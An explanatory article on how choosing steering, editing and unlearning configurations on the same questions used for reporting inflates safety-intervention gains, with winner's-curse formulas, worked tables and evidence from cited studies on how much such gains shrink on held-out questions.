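# Inflated gains from tuning safety interventions on their own evaluation sets

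## What does it mean to tune a safety intervention on its own evaluation set?

A safety intervention is a change that researchers make to an already trained language model so that it behaves more safely or more truthfully. They can change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, or its activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. Every intervention has settings to choose, and one full set of choices is a configuration. Researchers usually try many configurations and keep the one that scores best. They tune the intervention on its own evaluation set when they make that choice using the same questions on which they later report success. Part of the reported score then comes from the search for a high-scoring configuration rather than from the intervention itself, and readers can't tell how much.

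### Steering, editing and unlearning

Steering works on activations. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, explain the idea with honesty as the example. Researchers give a model some prompts that tell it to be honest and others that tell it to lie, record the activations for both, and take the difference. The result is a vector, a direction in the model's internal space that stands for honesty. The simplest way to use it is to add it back in while the model writes:

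h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one of a language model's several dozen layers, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength.

Researchers have to find the layer and the strength by experiment, because theory does not supply them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a stronger push brings out more of the wanted trait, but too strong a push makes the text incoherent. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, saw this incoherence when they steered two models away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. They fixed the layer in advance and tried eight strengths for each model, four positive and four negative. At one of the strongest settings, a model did little but repeat "the truth that is the truth". The best layer also differs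 between behaviours and between models, so Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested 22 layers at 5 strengths each, or 110 steered runs for every behaviour on every model.

Model editing gives a model a new answer to one specific fact without full retraining. An example from Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, has the edit prompt "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target answer "Horacio Coppola". Three scores are usual:

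- Reliability: does the edited model give the target answer to the edit prompt?
- Generalization: does it also give that answer to a rewording, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- Locality: does it still answer unrelated questions as before, such as when the clock tower in London was built?

Editing methods also have settings. For example, those that use brief extra training need a learning rate and a number of passes over the data.

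Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest. The ideal check would compare the result with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, but for large models that costs too much. Researchers instead use two lists of questions. The forget set holds questions the model should no longer be able to answer, and the retain set holds questions it should still answer. One early benchmark paired 300 questions about the Harry Potter books with standard tests of general ability. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used this two-list design.

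### Training, tuning and test sets

An old rule in machine learning is to divide the questions into three sets, so that choosing a configuration doesn't inflate the reported score. Researchers build the intervention from a training set, choose its configuration on a tuning set (also called a validation set), and use a test set only for the final result. Questions that weren't used to build the intervention or choose its configuration are called held-out. Hundia and colleagues followed this rule in their multiple-choice experiments, building each vector from 300 examples, choosing the layer and strength on 50 others, and reporting accuracy on a further 50.

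The rule exists because a score on a limited number of questions partly reflects luck. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) write the score as the sum of the accuracy a configuration would have on the whole population of questions and a bias that depends on which questions happen to be in the set. Searching for the highest score therefore favours configurations that were lucky on those questions, and that luck does not carry over to new ones.

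To measure the effect, they subtract the test score of the configuration picked on the tuning set from that of the configuration picked on the test set. This difference can never be negative, because the configuration picked on the test set has, by definition, the highest test score. They found a real excess on all five image and language benchmarks they tested, but it was often small compared with other sources of noise, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They also found that the practice is common. Benchmark owners often withhold the official test answers, so researchers tune and report on the one labelled set they have.

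That is fairly reassuring for ordinary classifiers and a search over 30 configurations. It does not necessarily apply to a steering search over 110 configurations with 50 test questions, because luck can inflate the best score more when there are more configurations and fewer questions.

Tuning and test questions can overlap even when researchers try to keep them apart. Kelkar and colleagues split their questions in half because, they write, choosing the intervention's strength on test data "would inflate the results". But they repeated the split with several random seeds and then chose one strength for all of them, so 12 to 15% of the test questions under each seed had been tuning questions under another. They disclose this overlap but have not measured its effect on their results.

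Using a weak tuning set is a different fault from tuning on the evaluation set. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* describes testing each combination of layer and strength on only five of the questions written for building the vectors. Tuning on so few questions may well lead to a poor configuration, but it cannot by itself raise the score on a separate test set. If anything, it makes the method look worse than it is.

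### How test questions get into a result

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. Leakage includes any route by which information about the test data reaches a model before the test. For safety interventions, the four routes that matter are fitting the intervention on test questions, choosing its configuration by test score, designing the method after reading the test questions, and deciding after the test which metric, model or benchmark to report.

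The plainest case is fitting an intervention on the test questions. Thaker and colleagues cite two unlearning papers that claimed success on the same questions used for training, although the benchmark supplied a held-out set. Another method first uses a classifier to decide whether a question belongs to the forget set or the retain set. Its developers trained that classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the separate text that the benchmark provides for unlearning. Model editing has a milder version of the problem, because reliability is measured with the same prompt that was used to make the edit. This is harmless as long as nobody treats reliability as evidence of how the edited model responds to other wordings.

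Choosing the configuration by test score is harder to spot, because the vector itself may come from separate data. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of text for building steering vectors. For each source, they searched over layers and strengths and kept the best score, which they call the source's steering potential. Every source got the same kind of search, so the comparison between sources is reasonably fair. The best source in their first comparison succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, but someone who had to fix the layer and strength beforehand should expect a lower rate. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, runs the same kind of search on a validation split instead.

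Layer and strength are only the most visible choices. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, catalogue 14 hyperparameters (settings that a researcher chooses) in a single steering pipeline, although their printed table has 15 rows. They fall into three stages:

| Stage | Examples of what researchers must choose |
|---|---|
| Building the contrasting examples | How to pair them, how many pairs, which model |
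| Computing the vector | Which method, where in the model to read activations, at which word position |
| Applying the vector | One layer or all, which dimensions, what strength, at which positions, how the model generates text |

If each of the 14 choices had only two options, there would be 16,384 configurations. No one runs them all, and Deshpande and colleagues held most of the choices fixed. But a team that adjusts a few choices while looking at test scores is searching that space, whether or not it records what it tried.

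Their own results show how easily careful people can miss this problem. They used steering to produce examples of bad answers, trained detectors on those examples, and compared them with detectors trained on examples obtained by prompting. They tuned their design on a held-out split, as they disclose. But they also report that the best steering configuration beats prompting on three of four concepts, where "best" means the highest test score among 28 configurations per concept. For hallucination, that configuration scored 0.9912 against 0.9892 for prompting, where 1 is perfect detection. The configuration with the highest validation score reached only 0.9884 on the test set, so choosing by validation score would have turned the win into a loss. Both gaps are too small to be strong evidence, but the count of three out of four still depends on whether configurations are chosen by test score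 or validation score.

Leakage can occur without any search, when the idea for a method comes from looking at the test questions. Thaker and colleagues built a deliberately crude "unlearning" method for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. It replaces the answer with a refusal whenever the question or answer contains the name of an author on the forget list. It scored between 99.7% and 100% on the forget questions and 100% on the retain questions. The method works because almost every question or answer in the benchmark contains the author's full name, which is obvious after reading a few of them. Splitting the questions into tuning and test halves at that point would not help, because the idea already came from the format they all share. Filters can be a sensible safeguard in practice, but unless questions in a new format are held out, there is hardly a way to design one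 without looking at the test.

Choosing which results to report is also a form of selection. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored four editing methods under several rules. One rule checks, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), whether the model would produce the target answer. Another checks only whether the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On one dataset with the model GPT-J, the method MEMIT ranked first of the four under the likelihood rule, with 0.866, and last under the token-by-token rule, with 0.312. Both figures are accurate, but a team that computes both and reports only the better one has selected its result, even if it chose every setting on held-out data. Leaving out models or conditions is selection too, though disclosing the omission helps a good deal. Kelkar and colleagues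 say that their main comparison is a subset of a 24-condition experiment and give results for four dropped conditions in an appendix, so readers can at least see those results.

### Three reasons why a gain shrinks

When a reported gain falls in a later test, selection is only one possible explanation. The fall, or shrinkage, can also come from distribution shift, meaning that the new questions differ in kind from the old ones, or from a flawed measure, meaning that the original score counted something other than the behaviour of interest. Kapoor and Narayanan draw similar lines. They list poor choice of metric separately from leakage, and they treat failure to generalize to a different population as a related but distinct limitation. (They do count it as leakage when the test set fails to represent the very population that a paper makes its claim about.)

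An invented example shows all three. A team wants a model to give more truthful answers about medicine. It tries 60 steering configurations on 100 exam-style questions, scores the answers with an automatic grader, and reports the best configuration, which raises the share of truthful answers by 18 percentage points. Another group then tests that configuration in three steps, comparing it with the unsteered model each time.

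| Test | Gain in points | Lost at this step | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 questions | 18 | | |
| 2,000 new exam-style questions, same grader | 11 | 7 | Selection effect |
| 2,000 questions from patients, same grader | 6 | 5 | Distribution shift |
| The same patient questions, with evasive answers no longer counted as truthful | 2 | 4 | Flawed measure |

If the second group had gone straight to the last test, it would have seen a fall from 18 to 2 and could not have told how much each cause contributed. It might have blamed the whole loss on the first team's tuning on the test set, which accounts for less than half of it. The order of the steps can also matter. If steering makes the model more evasive on exam questions than on patients' questions, correcting the grader first would divide the loss differently. A held-out test set guards only against the selection effect. The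 11 points on new exam questions are free of that effect but still include all the credit the grader gives for evasive answers.

### Why the number matters more for a safeguard

Ordinary benchmark scores have all of these problems too. Thaker and colleagues consider the objection that every evaluation of language models is brittle. They reply that for ordinary abilities, brittleness mainly means that users should expect variable output and read leaderboards with caution, while for unlearning it can determine whether private information stays private.

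Suppose a paper reports that an intervention blocks 98% of dangerous requests, but the true figure is 94%. The score is only four points too high, yet three times as many dangerous requests get through as the paper reports. Fregonara and colleagues found that test tuning preserves the ranking of methods, which is enough for deciding which method to study next. But deciding whether a model is safe to release requires knowing the actual block rate, which selection inflates.

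Most of the papers above compare research methods and do not claim to certify a product. Benchmark developers also often include warnings. The WMDP paper, which introduced a set of questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, warns that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that later evaluated unlearning on WMDP alone.

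## How large a gain can selection alone produce?

Choosing the best of 100 configurations on a 100-question test set can make an intervention that does nothing look 12 points better than no intervention. Calculating this gain requires only the number of configurations researchers tried and how much each score varies by chance.

### The best of many useless configurations

Suppose a model answers half of a large population of yes/no questions correctly, and steering doesn't change that rate at any layer or strength. Researchers score each configuration on n questions. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard error of

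σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true share of correct answers. With 100 questions and p = 0.5, σ is 5 percentage points.

A single useless configuration has about a 2% chance of scoring 60% or more, which is two standard errors above its true score. If researchers try 100 such configurations and the errors in their scores are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is about 90%.

The average lead of the winner follows from the same reasoning. If κ is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve, then

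κ = ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. For each value z, the formula uses the probability that one of the K configurations lands there while the other K − 1 fall below it. The best configuration appears to gain κσ, although its true gain is zero.

| Configurations tried (K) | Winner's apparent gain | With 50 questions | With 100 questions | With 2,500 questions |
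|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 10.9 points | 7.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 17.7 points | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 22.9 points | 16.2 points | 3.2 points |

The size of the test set affects the false gain more than the number of configurations tried. Trying 1,000 configurations instead of 10 roughly doubles the false gain, while using 100 questions instead of 2,500 multiplies it by five.

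Decision theorists call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) cites analyses of it from 1984 and 2006, so the effect was studied long before steering existed.

### When some configurations really work

Most searches presumably include some configurations that help. Let the true gains vary between configurations with a standard deviation of τ, around an average of zero. A measured gain is the true gain plus luck, so measured gains have a variance of τ² + σ². The winner's measured gain is therefore κ√(τ² + σ²) on average, and its expected true gain is this fraction of the measured one:

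τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between configurations. If σ is much larger than τ, the ranking of configurations and the winner's lead are both mostly due to luck.

Take 100 configurations whose true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points:

| Questions | σ | Winner's measured gain | Real share | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
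| 100 | 5 points | 14.6 points | 26% | 3.9 points |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 7.9 points | 90% | 7.1 points |

Selecting on the smaller test set produces a larger reported gain but a worse intervention. The best of these 100 configurations has a true gain of about 7.5 points on average. Researchers who test on 2,500 questions choose one nearly as good, while those who test on 100 questions usually choose a worse one and report nearly four times its true gain.

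These figures assume that luck and true gains both follow a bell curve and are independent of each other and between configurations, that every score has the same standard error, and that the average configuration neither helps nor harms. The last assumption is doubtful for steering, because strong settings often make the text incoherent. If the average configuration lowers the score by 5 points, the winner's expected true gain is −5 points plus the real share of its lead over that average. In the 100-question case, the winner would then appear to gain 9.6 points but actually make the model about 1 point worse.

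Assuming a bell curve can cause errors in either direction. If one layer works very well and the others do nothing, a large measured gain is more likely to be real than the formula implies. If the variation comes mainly from a few disastrous settings, τ will be large even though the good configurations barely differ, and the formula will overstate how much of the measured gain is real.

The calculation also assumes that errors average out to zero, which can be false when the measure is flawed. Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in cities, with no policy able to improve employment over random placement. The usual evaluation, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new policy, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. They also show that using separate data to choose and to evaluate a policy doesn't fix this when the predictive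 model has systematic errors. An automatic grader with a consistent blind spot could plausibly cause the same problem in steering, since a search would favour configurations whose scores are inflated by the blind spot, and their scores on held-out questions would be inflated too.

### Why real searches usually inflate less

In a real search, the luck of different configurations is correlated. Steering at layer 15 and at layer 16 with the same strength will probably produce many of the same answers, so if one is lucky on a test set, the other tends to be lucky too. If every pair of configurations has luck with correlation ρ, the winner's false gain falls from κσ to κσ√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 cuts the false gain by 29%, and a correlation of 0.9 by 68%.

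In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how alike 66 image classifiers were on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. For classifiers of that accuracy, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, enough to remove over a third of the false gain. Similarity also stayed high among models from a large random hyperparameter search, which is closer to what steering researchers do.

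Paired comparison reduces the noise further. If the steered and unsteered models answer the same questions, only questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the measured gain. Suppose steering changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of questions, with as many improvements as losses. The standard error of the gain on 100 questions is then √(0.1/100), or 3.2 points. Comparing the two models on separate sets of 100 questions would give 7.1 points.

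Every configuration is compared with the same unsteered model, so chance error in that model's score raises or lowers all the measured gains together and doesn't affect which configuration wins. If this shared error accounts for half of the variance in the measured gains, the best of 100 useless configurations appears to gain 5.6 points on 100 questions, rather than 12.5. A gain of 5.6 points is still as large as many that researchers would want to publish.

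### The test sets in steering research are small

Hundia and colleagues used 50 tuning and 50 test questions in their multiple-choice experiments, and 32 of each for open-ended answers. They say these sizes match earlier work and cite two 2024 steering papers, one by Rimsky and colleagues and one by Arditi and colleagues. For a score near 50%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points with 50 questions. With 32, it would be 8.8 points if a grader marked each answer only as right or wrong.

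If none of the 110 configurations in their sweep had any real benefit and chance affected each one independently, the best would appear to gain about 18 points on the 50 tuning questions. Under the milder assumptions above (steering affects 10% of answers, and configurations share half of the variance), the apparent gain would be about 8 points. Strong steering changes far more than 10% of answers, so 8 points is probably too low for a sweep that includes high strengths.

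Their reported scores come from the separate test questions, so they don't include this inflation. Some of their gains are also far too large to come from luck. With the best layer, the share of Gemma-2-9B's answers that preferred a small immediate reward rose from 24% to 98%. The same model's gain on a test of survival instinct was smaller, at 16 points (from 68% to 84%). A researcher who tuned and reported on the same 50 questions could get a gain of that size from selection alone if the configurations' chance errors were nearly independent.

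Small test sets also make comparisons between methods less precise. Hundia and colleagues propose a way to choose the layer that takes less compute than the full sweep. Its median difference in accuracy from the full sweep is 0.02, or one question out of 50. They acknowledge the limited precision and rely on medians over 15 combinations of model and behaviour, which are more informative than any single comparison.

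### What happened when researchers measured the effect

The closest check of this noise model comes from prompt rewriting rather than steering, editing or unlearning. Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites and scores them on a small selection set. The best rewrite replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages, and solving grade-school math problems.

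To test the model of selection, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. They split these at random, using between 8 and 256 as a pretend selection set and the rest to estimate each rewrite's true score. In each round, they picked the rewrite with the best score on the selection set and compared its lead over the round's average there with its lead on the remaining questions. They did this for 200 splits in each of nine settings, which differed in model, task and the software that ran the model.

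With 16 selection questions, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The fraction from the noise model, which has the same form as τ²/(τ² + σ²), differed from the observed fraction by 0.064 on average. Replacing the bell curve with the actual distribution of true effects reduced the average difference to 0.034. That is good agreement, but the model's inputs came from estimates on the same runs, so it tests the form of the equation more than the ability to predict shrinkage in advance.

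A harder check used a prior, meaning an assumed distribution of true effects, that they had fixed from separate pilot runs. They looked at 72 cases in which a rewrite replaced the original instruction in the first round. In those cases the measured gains overstated the held-out gains by the following amounts:

| Selection questions | Observed overstatement | Overstatement from the model |
|---|---|---|
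| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The model's errors are larger in individual settings than on average. With 16 questions, the observed overstatement was 1.9 points in one setting, where the model predicted 5.9, and 12.9 points in another, where it predicted 7.0. The model seems useful for judging whether the overstatement is likely to be large, but not for correcting a particular result.

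The model values in that table are higher than the plain formula would give because the loop keeps a rewrite only if it appears to help. This kind of filter inflates measured gains even without a search. Hu and Tang consider a single change that truly lowers the score by one standard error. If researchers keep such changes only when the measured gain is positive, the gains they keep are overstated by 1.53 standard errors on average, about as much as for the best of ten useless configurations. A team that tries one steering vector and writes it up only if it appears to work is applying a similar filter.

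Reusing the same selection questions for many rounds let the inflation build up. In a pre-registered study by Hu and Tang, the final score on 16 selection questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment, they started from an already good instruction. Over the first four runs with 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

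They found the same pattern in GEPA, a published tool for optimizing prompts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation score on the bank messages rose 18.8 points, while its held-out score rose 1.2. This doesn't undermine the gains published in the GEPA paper, which reports results on separate test sets. GEPA's large overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times the noise model's estimate, probably because GEPA had already used the validation questions to decide which candidates to keep.

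Selection should inflate gains for safety interventions too, since the effect requires only noisy scores and a choice of the best one. But these numbers don't transfer directly, because the size of the inflation depends on how much the configurations truly differ and how correlated the noise in their scores is. Both could be quite different for steering vectors.

Larger evaluation sets and shorter searches give much smaller effects. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The best prompt's score on the questions used to pick it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, averaged over models and search budgets.

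Even this probably overstates the selection effect. Zhang and colleagues' reference is a weighted average over all the prompts that survived the search, and the weights are nearly equal, since a prompt that scores 10 percentage points higher gets only about 11% more weight. Part of the excess is therefore the best prompt's real advantage over the others. When they pick the best prompt on one half of the questions and score it on the other half, it scores only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the naive winner. That gap is a better estimate of how much selection added.

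### Does reusing a test set matter in practice?

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little evidence that years of reusing the same test sets had made published progress in machine learning largely a matter of luck. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the best-known test of this question, they built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet and by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10.

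Recht and colleagues divided the fall in accuracy into three parts: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the old and new images, and ordinary sampling error. Sampling error was too small to explain the fall. To separate the other two, they compared older and newer classifiers. Newer classifiers follow more years of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost more accuracy if adaptation were the cause. They lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which makes this mostly a case of distribution shift.

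Evidence from competitions is similar. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reviews work on Kaggle, a site where thousands of teams can compete on one dataset, and reports that public leaderboard rankings predicted rankings on private test data very well.

This evidence deserves weight, but it comes from much larger test sets than steering researchers use. Mania and colleagues used the 50,000 images on which ImageNet researchers usually report results. At 76% accuracy, the standard error is 0.2 points, so even the best of 1,000 useless variants would appear to gain only about 0.6 points. With 50 yes/no questions, the same search could produce an apparent gain of 23 points. The reassuring results are therefore expected from the formula, and they don't show that selection is harmless on small sets.

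The experiments of Fregonara and colleagues fit this reading. With 30 configurations, tuning on the test set added 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, where they drew their splits from 60,000 images. It added 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where they had only 2,767 examples to split.

The size of the bias also depends on how people search. The formulas above apply to a fixed list of configurations, for which the worst error grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of K. Mania and colleagues note that someone who uses each score to design the next attempt can in theory produce a much larger bias, which grows with the square root of K. A standard explanation for why this rarely happens is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the current record, so they learn little about the test set's quirks from failed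 attempts.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several scores. There is then more than one record to beat, since an attempt can be the best under some weighting of the criteria even if it is mediocre overall. Many more attempts therefore give the developer useful information about the test set. They prove that if the number of criteria stays fixed, the number of test questions needed for reliable results grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of that logarithm, the number of questions needed grows with the square root of the number of attempts.

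Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attacker submitted thousands of random combinations of two models and used the feedback to build a final entry. In one version, the feedback included scores on each criterion for any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every criterion. The final entry then ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the feedback consisted only of new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development. Steering researchers usually watch several scores, such as the target behaviour and fluency, but they make far fewer attempts.

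Selection has had a documented effect on at least one major ranking of language models, Chatbot Arena, which rates models by asking people to vote between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site allowed a few companies to test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 rating points. Experiments on the live site confirmed that submitting several versions can give an advantage even when the models are identical.

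Test questions that leak into the training data can also inflate language-model benchmark scores, even if nobody has searched over configurations. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers, and that giving no credit for these questions lowers some scores considerably and changes the ranking. Leakage should distort a steering gain less than a raw score, because the steered and unsteered models have seen the same leaked questions.

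Rankings largely survive test-set tuning when every model is tuned that way, a condition that steering papers often fail to meet. In the experiments of Fregonara and colleagues, only 2 of 40 models changed places when all were tuned on the test set. When one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival that they had trailed under fair tuning. A steering paper that picks its configuration by test score and compares it with the unsteered model makes the second kind of comparison, because the unsteered model has no layer or strength to tune.

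## How much do steering gains shrink when settings are chosen on held-out questions?

In the few steering papers that allow a comparison, gains mostly shrink by less than a tenth when researchers choose the settings on one set of questions and test on another. Ye and colleagues' results imply that the gap between two ways of building a steering vector shrinks by 8 to 9%, though their comparison shows only part of the selection effect. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found almost no average loss in gains over the unsteered model.

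### The gap between two tuned conditions

Ye and colleagues compared different sources of text for building steering vectors. One source, called prompt-only, was an instruction to behave in some way, such as using many emoji, followed by a question. They read the activations at its last token, just before the model would answer. Another source, called answer-only, was a finished answer showing the behaviour, and they averaged the activations over all its tokens. They built vectors for 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry and refusing to answer, and asked each steered model 70 to 100 everyday questions per target. A response counted as a success if a judge model found the target behaviour in readable text.

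For most of their vectors, they tried four layers for reading the activations, four for adding the vector, and a range of strengths. The main results use the best score from this grid. In an appendix, they split the questions at random five times, each time choosing both layers and the strength on one part and scoring that configuration on the other.

The appendix gives each source's lead over the answer-only source but not the success rates, so the matching leads for the main results are calculated by subtracting the answer-only success rate. On Llama, for example, prompt-only vectors succeeded 33.6% of the time and answer-only vectors 11.9%, a lead of 21.7 points. The table also includes a hybrid source, which adds worked examples to the instruction and stops just before the behaviour would appear.

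| Source and model | Lead with the best score kept | Lead on held-out questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 points | 19.8 points | 9% |
| Prompt-only, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 points | 28.7 points | 8% |
| Prompt-only, Gemma-2-9B | 30.5 points | 28.1 points | 8% |
| Hybrid, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 points | 25.3 points | 6% |
| Hybrid, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7 points | 41.4 points | 7% |
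| Hybrid, Gemma-2-9B | 34.4 points | 32.0 points | 7% |

These losses are rough estimates, because the uncertainty interval for each of the six held-out leads includes the original lead. The first interval, for example, runs from 14.7 to 24.9 points, and the original lead was 21.7. All six leads fell, but they share questions and the answer-only baseline, so the drops are not independent evidence.

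The success rates themselves may well shrink more than the leads. Suppose the chosen prompt-only configuration would score A on new questions and the chosen answer-only configuration would score B, and the search inflates these scores by a and b. The lead in the main results is then

(A + a) − (B + b) = (A − B) + (a − b)

Testing on held-out questions shrinks the lead only by the difference between the points the search added to each score. Both sources got the same kind of search on the same questions, so these added points are probably similar and largely cancel. If the search added 6 points to the prompt-only score and 4 to the answer-only score, the lead would shrink by only 2 points, which is about the drop observed.

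Without held-out success rates, nobody can calculate a and b separately. But b is unlikely to be negative, so a is probably at least 1.9 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and could be several times that. If a paper reported the prompt-only success rate, or its rise over the unsteered model, that figure would fall by the full a on held-out questions. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their absolute numbers "may overstate" what a single preselected setting would achieve.

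Choosing settings on only some of the questions can also lead to a worse configuration, so some of the loss may not reflect inflation.

These leads are large, so a loss of about two points is a small share of them. Hu and Tang found overstatements of similar size when they ran the prompt optimizer GEPA with 256 validation questions, but the gains there were smaller. On two tasks, the gains measured on the validation questions were 3.0 and 3.7 points, while the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9, so luck accounted for about three-quarters of the first apparent gain and half of the second.

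The choice of judge is a problem of measurement rather than selection, but changing it affected two of the three prompt-only leads far more than holding out questions did. When Ye and colleagues rescored the outputs with a more lenient judge model, the lead fell from 30.5 to 19.4 points on Gemma and from 31.3 to 22.1 on Qwen, but only from 21.7 to 20.8 on Llama.

The held-out check also omits the paper's new method, tail subtraction, which subtracts the activations that the final question produces without the instruction and examples. For vectors built by averaging on Gemma, it raised the success rate to 86.3%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary contrasting examples. Both figures are the best from a grid of settings, so 86.3% is likely too high, but most of the 26-point lead would probably remain on held-out questions.

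### Gains over the unsteered model

Raj's study has only one tuned condition, so the selection effect doesn't cancel out. It uses contrastive activation addition (CAA), which builds a steering vector from matched answers that do and don't show a behaviour. Raj tested CAA on four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, steering both towards and away from each behaviour. The study measures the probability the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour, compared with the alternative.

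Raj built the vectors on one set of questions and chose the layer on a validation set. At that layer, Raj chose the strength with the largest validation gain, provided it didn't lower general ability too much, then ran the test without changing the configuration. Across 109 configurations, the average gain was 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions.

This is the most direct evidence available on the question, and it is reassuring, but several features of the design made a small selection effect more likely. Probabilities are less noisy than right-or-wrong scores, and most of the validation sets had 190 to 300 questions (the smallest had 68). After fixing the layer, Raj chose among only four strengths in each direction, and the limit on lost ability presumably often determined the choice. Validation and test gains typically differed by 1.9 points, so a single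 result is less reliable than the average suggests.

On new questions, steering still changed the behaviour far more often than it stayed within the limit on lost ability. Raj measured accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and required the lower end of the 95% interval for the change to show a drop smaller than a set limit on each one. A limit of 1 point ruled out steering in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Of the other 24, 23 still changed the behaviour on test questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 configurations passed both tests.

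Selection probably explains part of this, because some settings that appear harmless only did well on the benchmark questions by chance. A paper has the same problem if it picks a steering strength for showing no loss of ability and then reports that lack of loss as a finding.

However, many of the failures may not reflect real damage, because the 1-point limit is very strict. If steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, the interval reaches about 1.1 points below the measured change. A harmless setting would then fail on a single benchmark about 59% of the time. Raj also warns that conservative intervals may partly explain the low survival rate.

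*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) nearly provides a third comparison. Its method, AUSteer, changes at most 100 individual dimensions of a model's activations instead of adding a whole vector. Feng, Li and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 for each of its two settings, the number of dimensions and the strength. They call this kind of sweep "the standard solution" in existing studies. They don't name a tuning set, and their table of dataset sizes lists only training pairs and test questions, so they probably ran the sweep on the test questions.

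They also repeated the search with 100 validation examples. On Llama-2-7B, the average score over five reasoning tasks was 56.0 without steering, 61.3 after the full sweep and 61.0 after the small search, so the gain from steering shrank by about 6%. AUSteer's lead over SADI, a rival steering method, shrank proportionally more, from 1.85 to 1.54 points on those tasks and from 2.9 to 2.2 points on reducing toxic text. But this comparison is unfair to AUSteer, because SADI kept the settings from its own full sweep.

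In another experiment, Feng and colleagues separately steered every fourth of the 128 dimensions in a single attention head, a small component of a layer. On 3,270 yes/no questions, the best dimension raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, while SADI reached 73.7%. If none of the 32 dimensions tested helped, the best would appear to gain at most about 1.6 points on average. The 4-point gain over the unsteered model is therefore too large to be luck, but the 0.8-point lead over SADI could be.

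### When random vectors produce part of the gain

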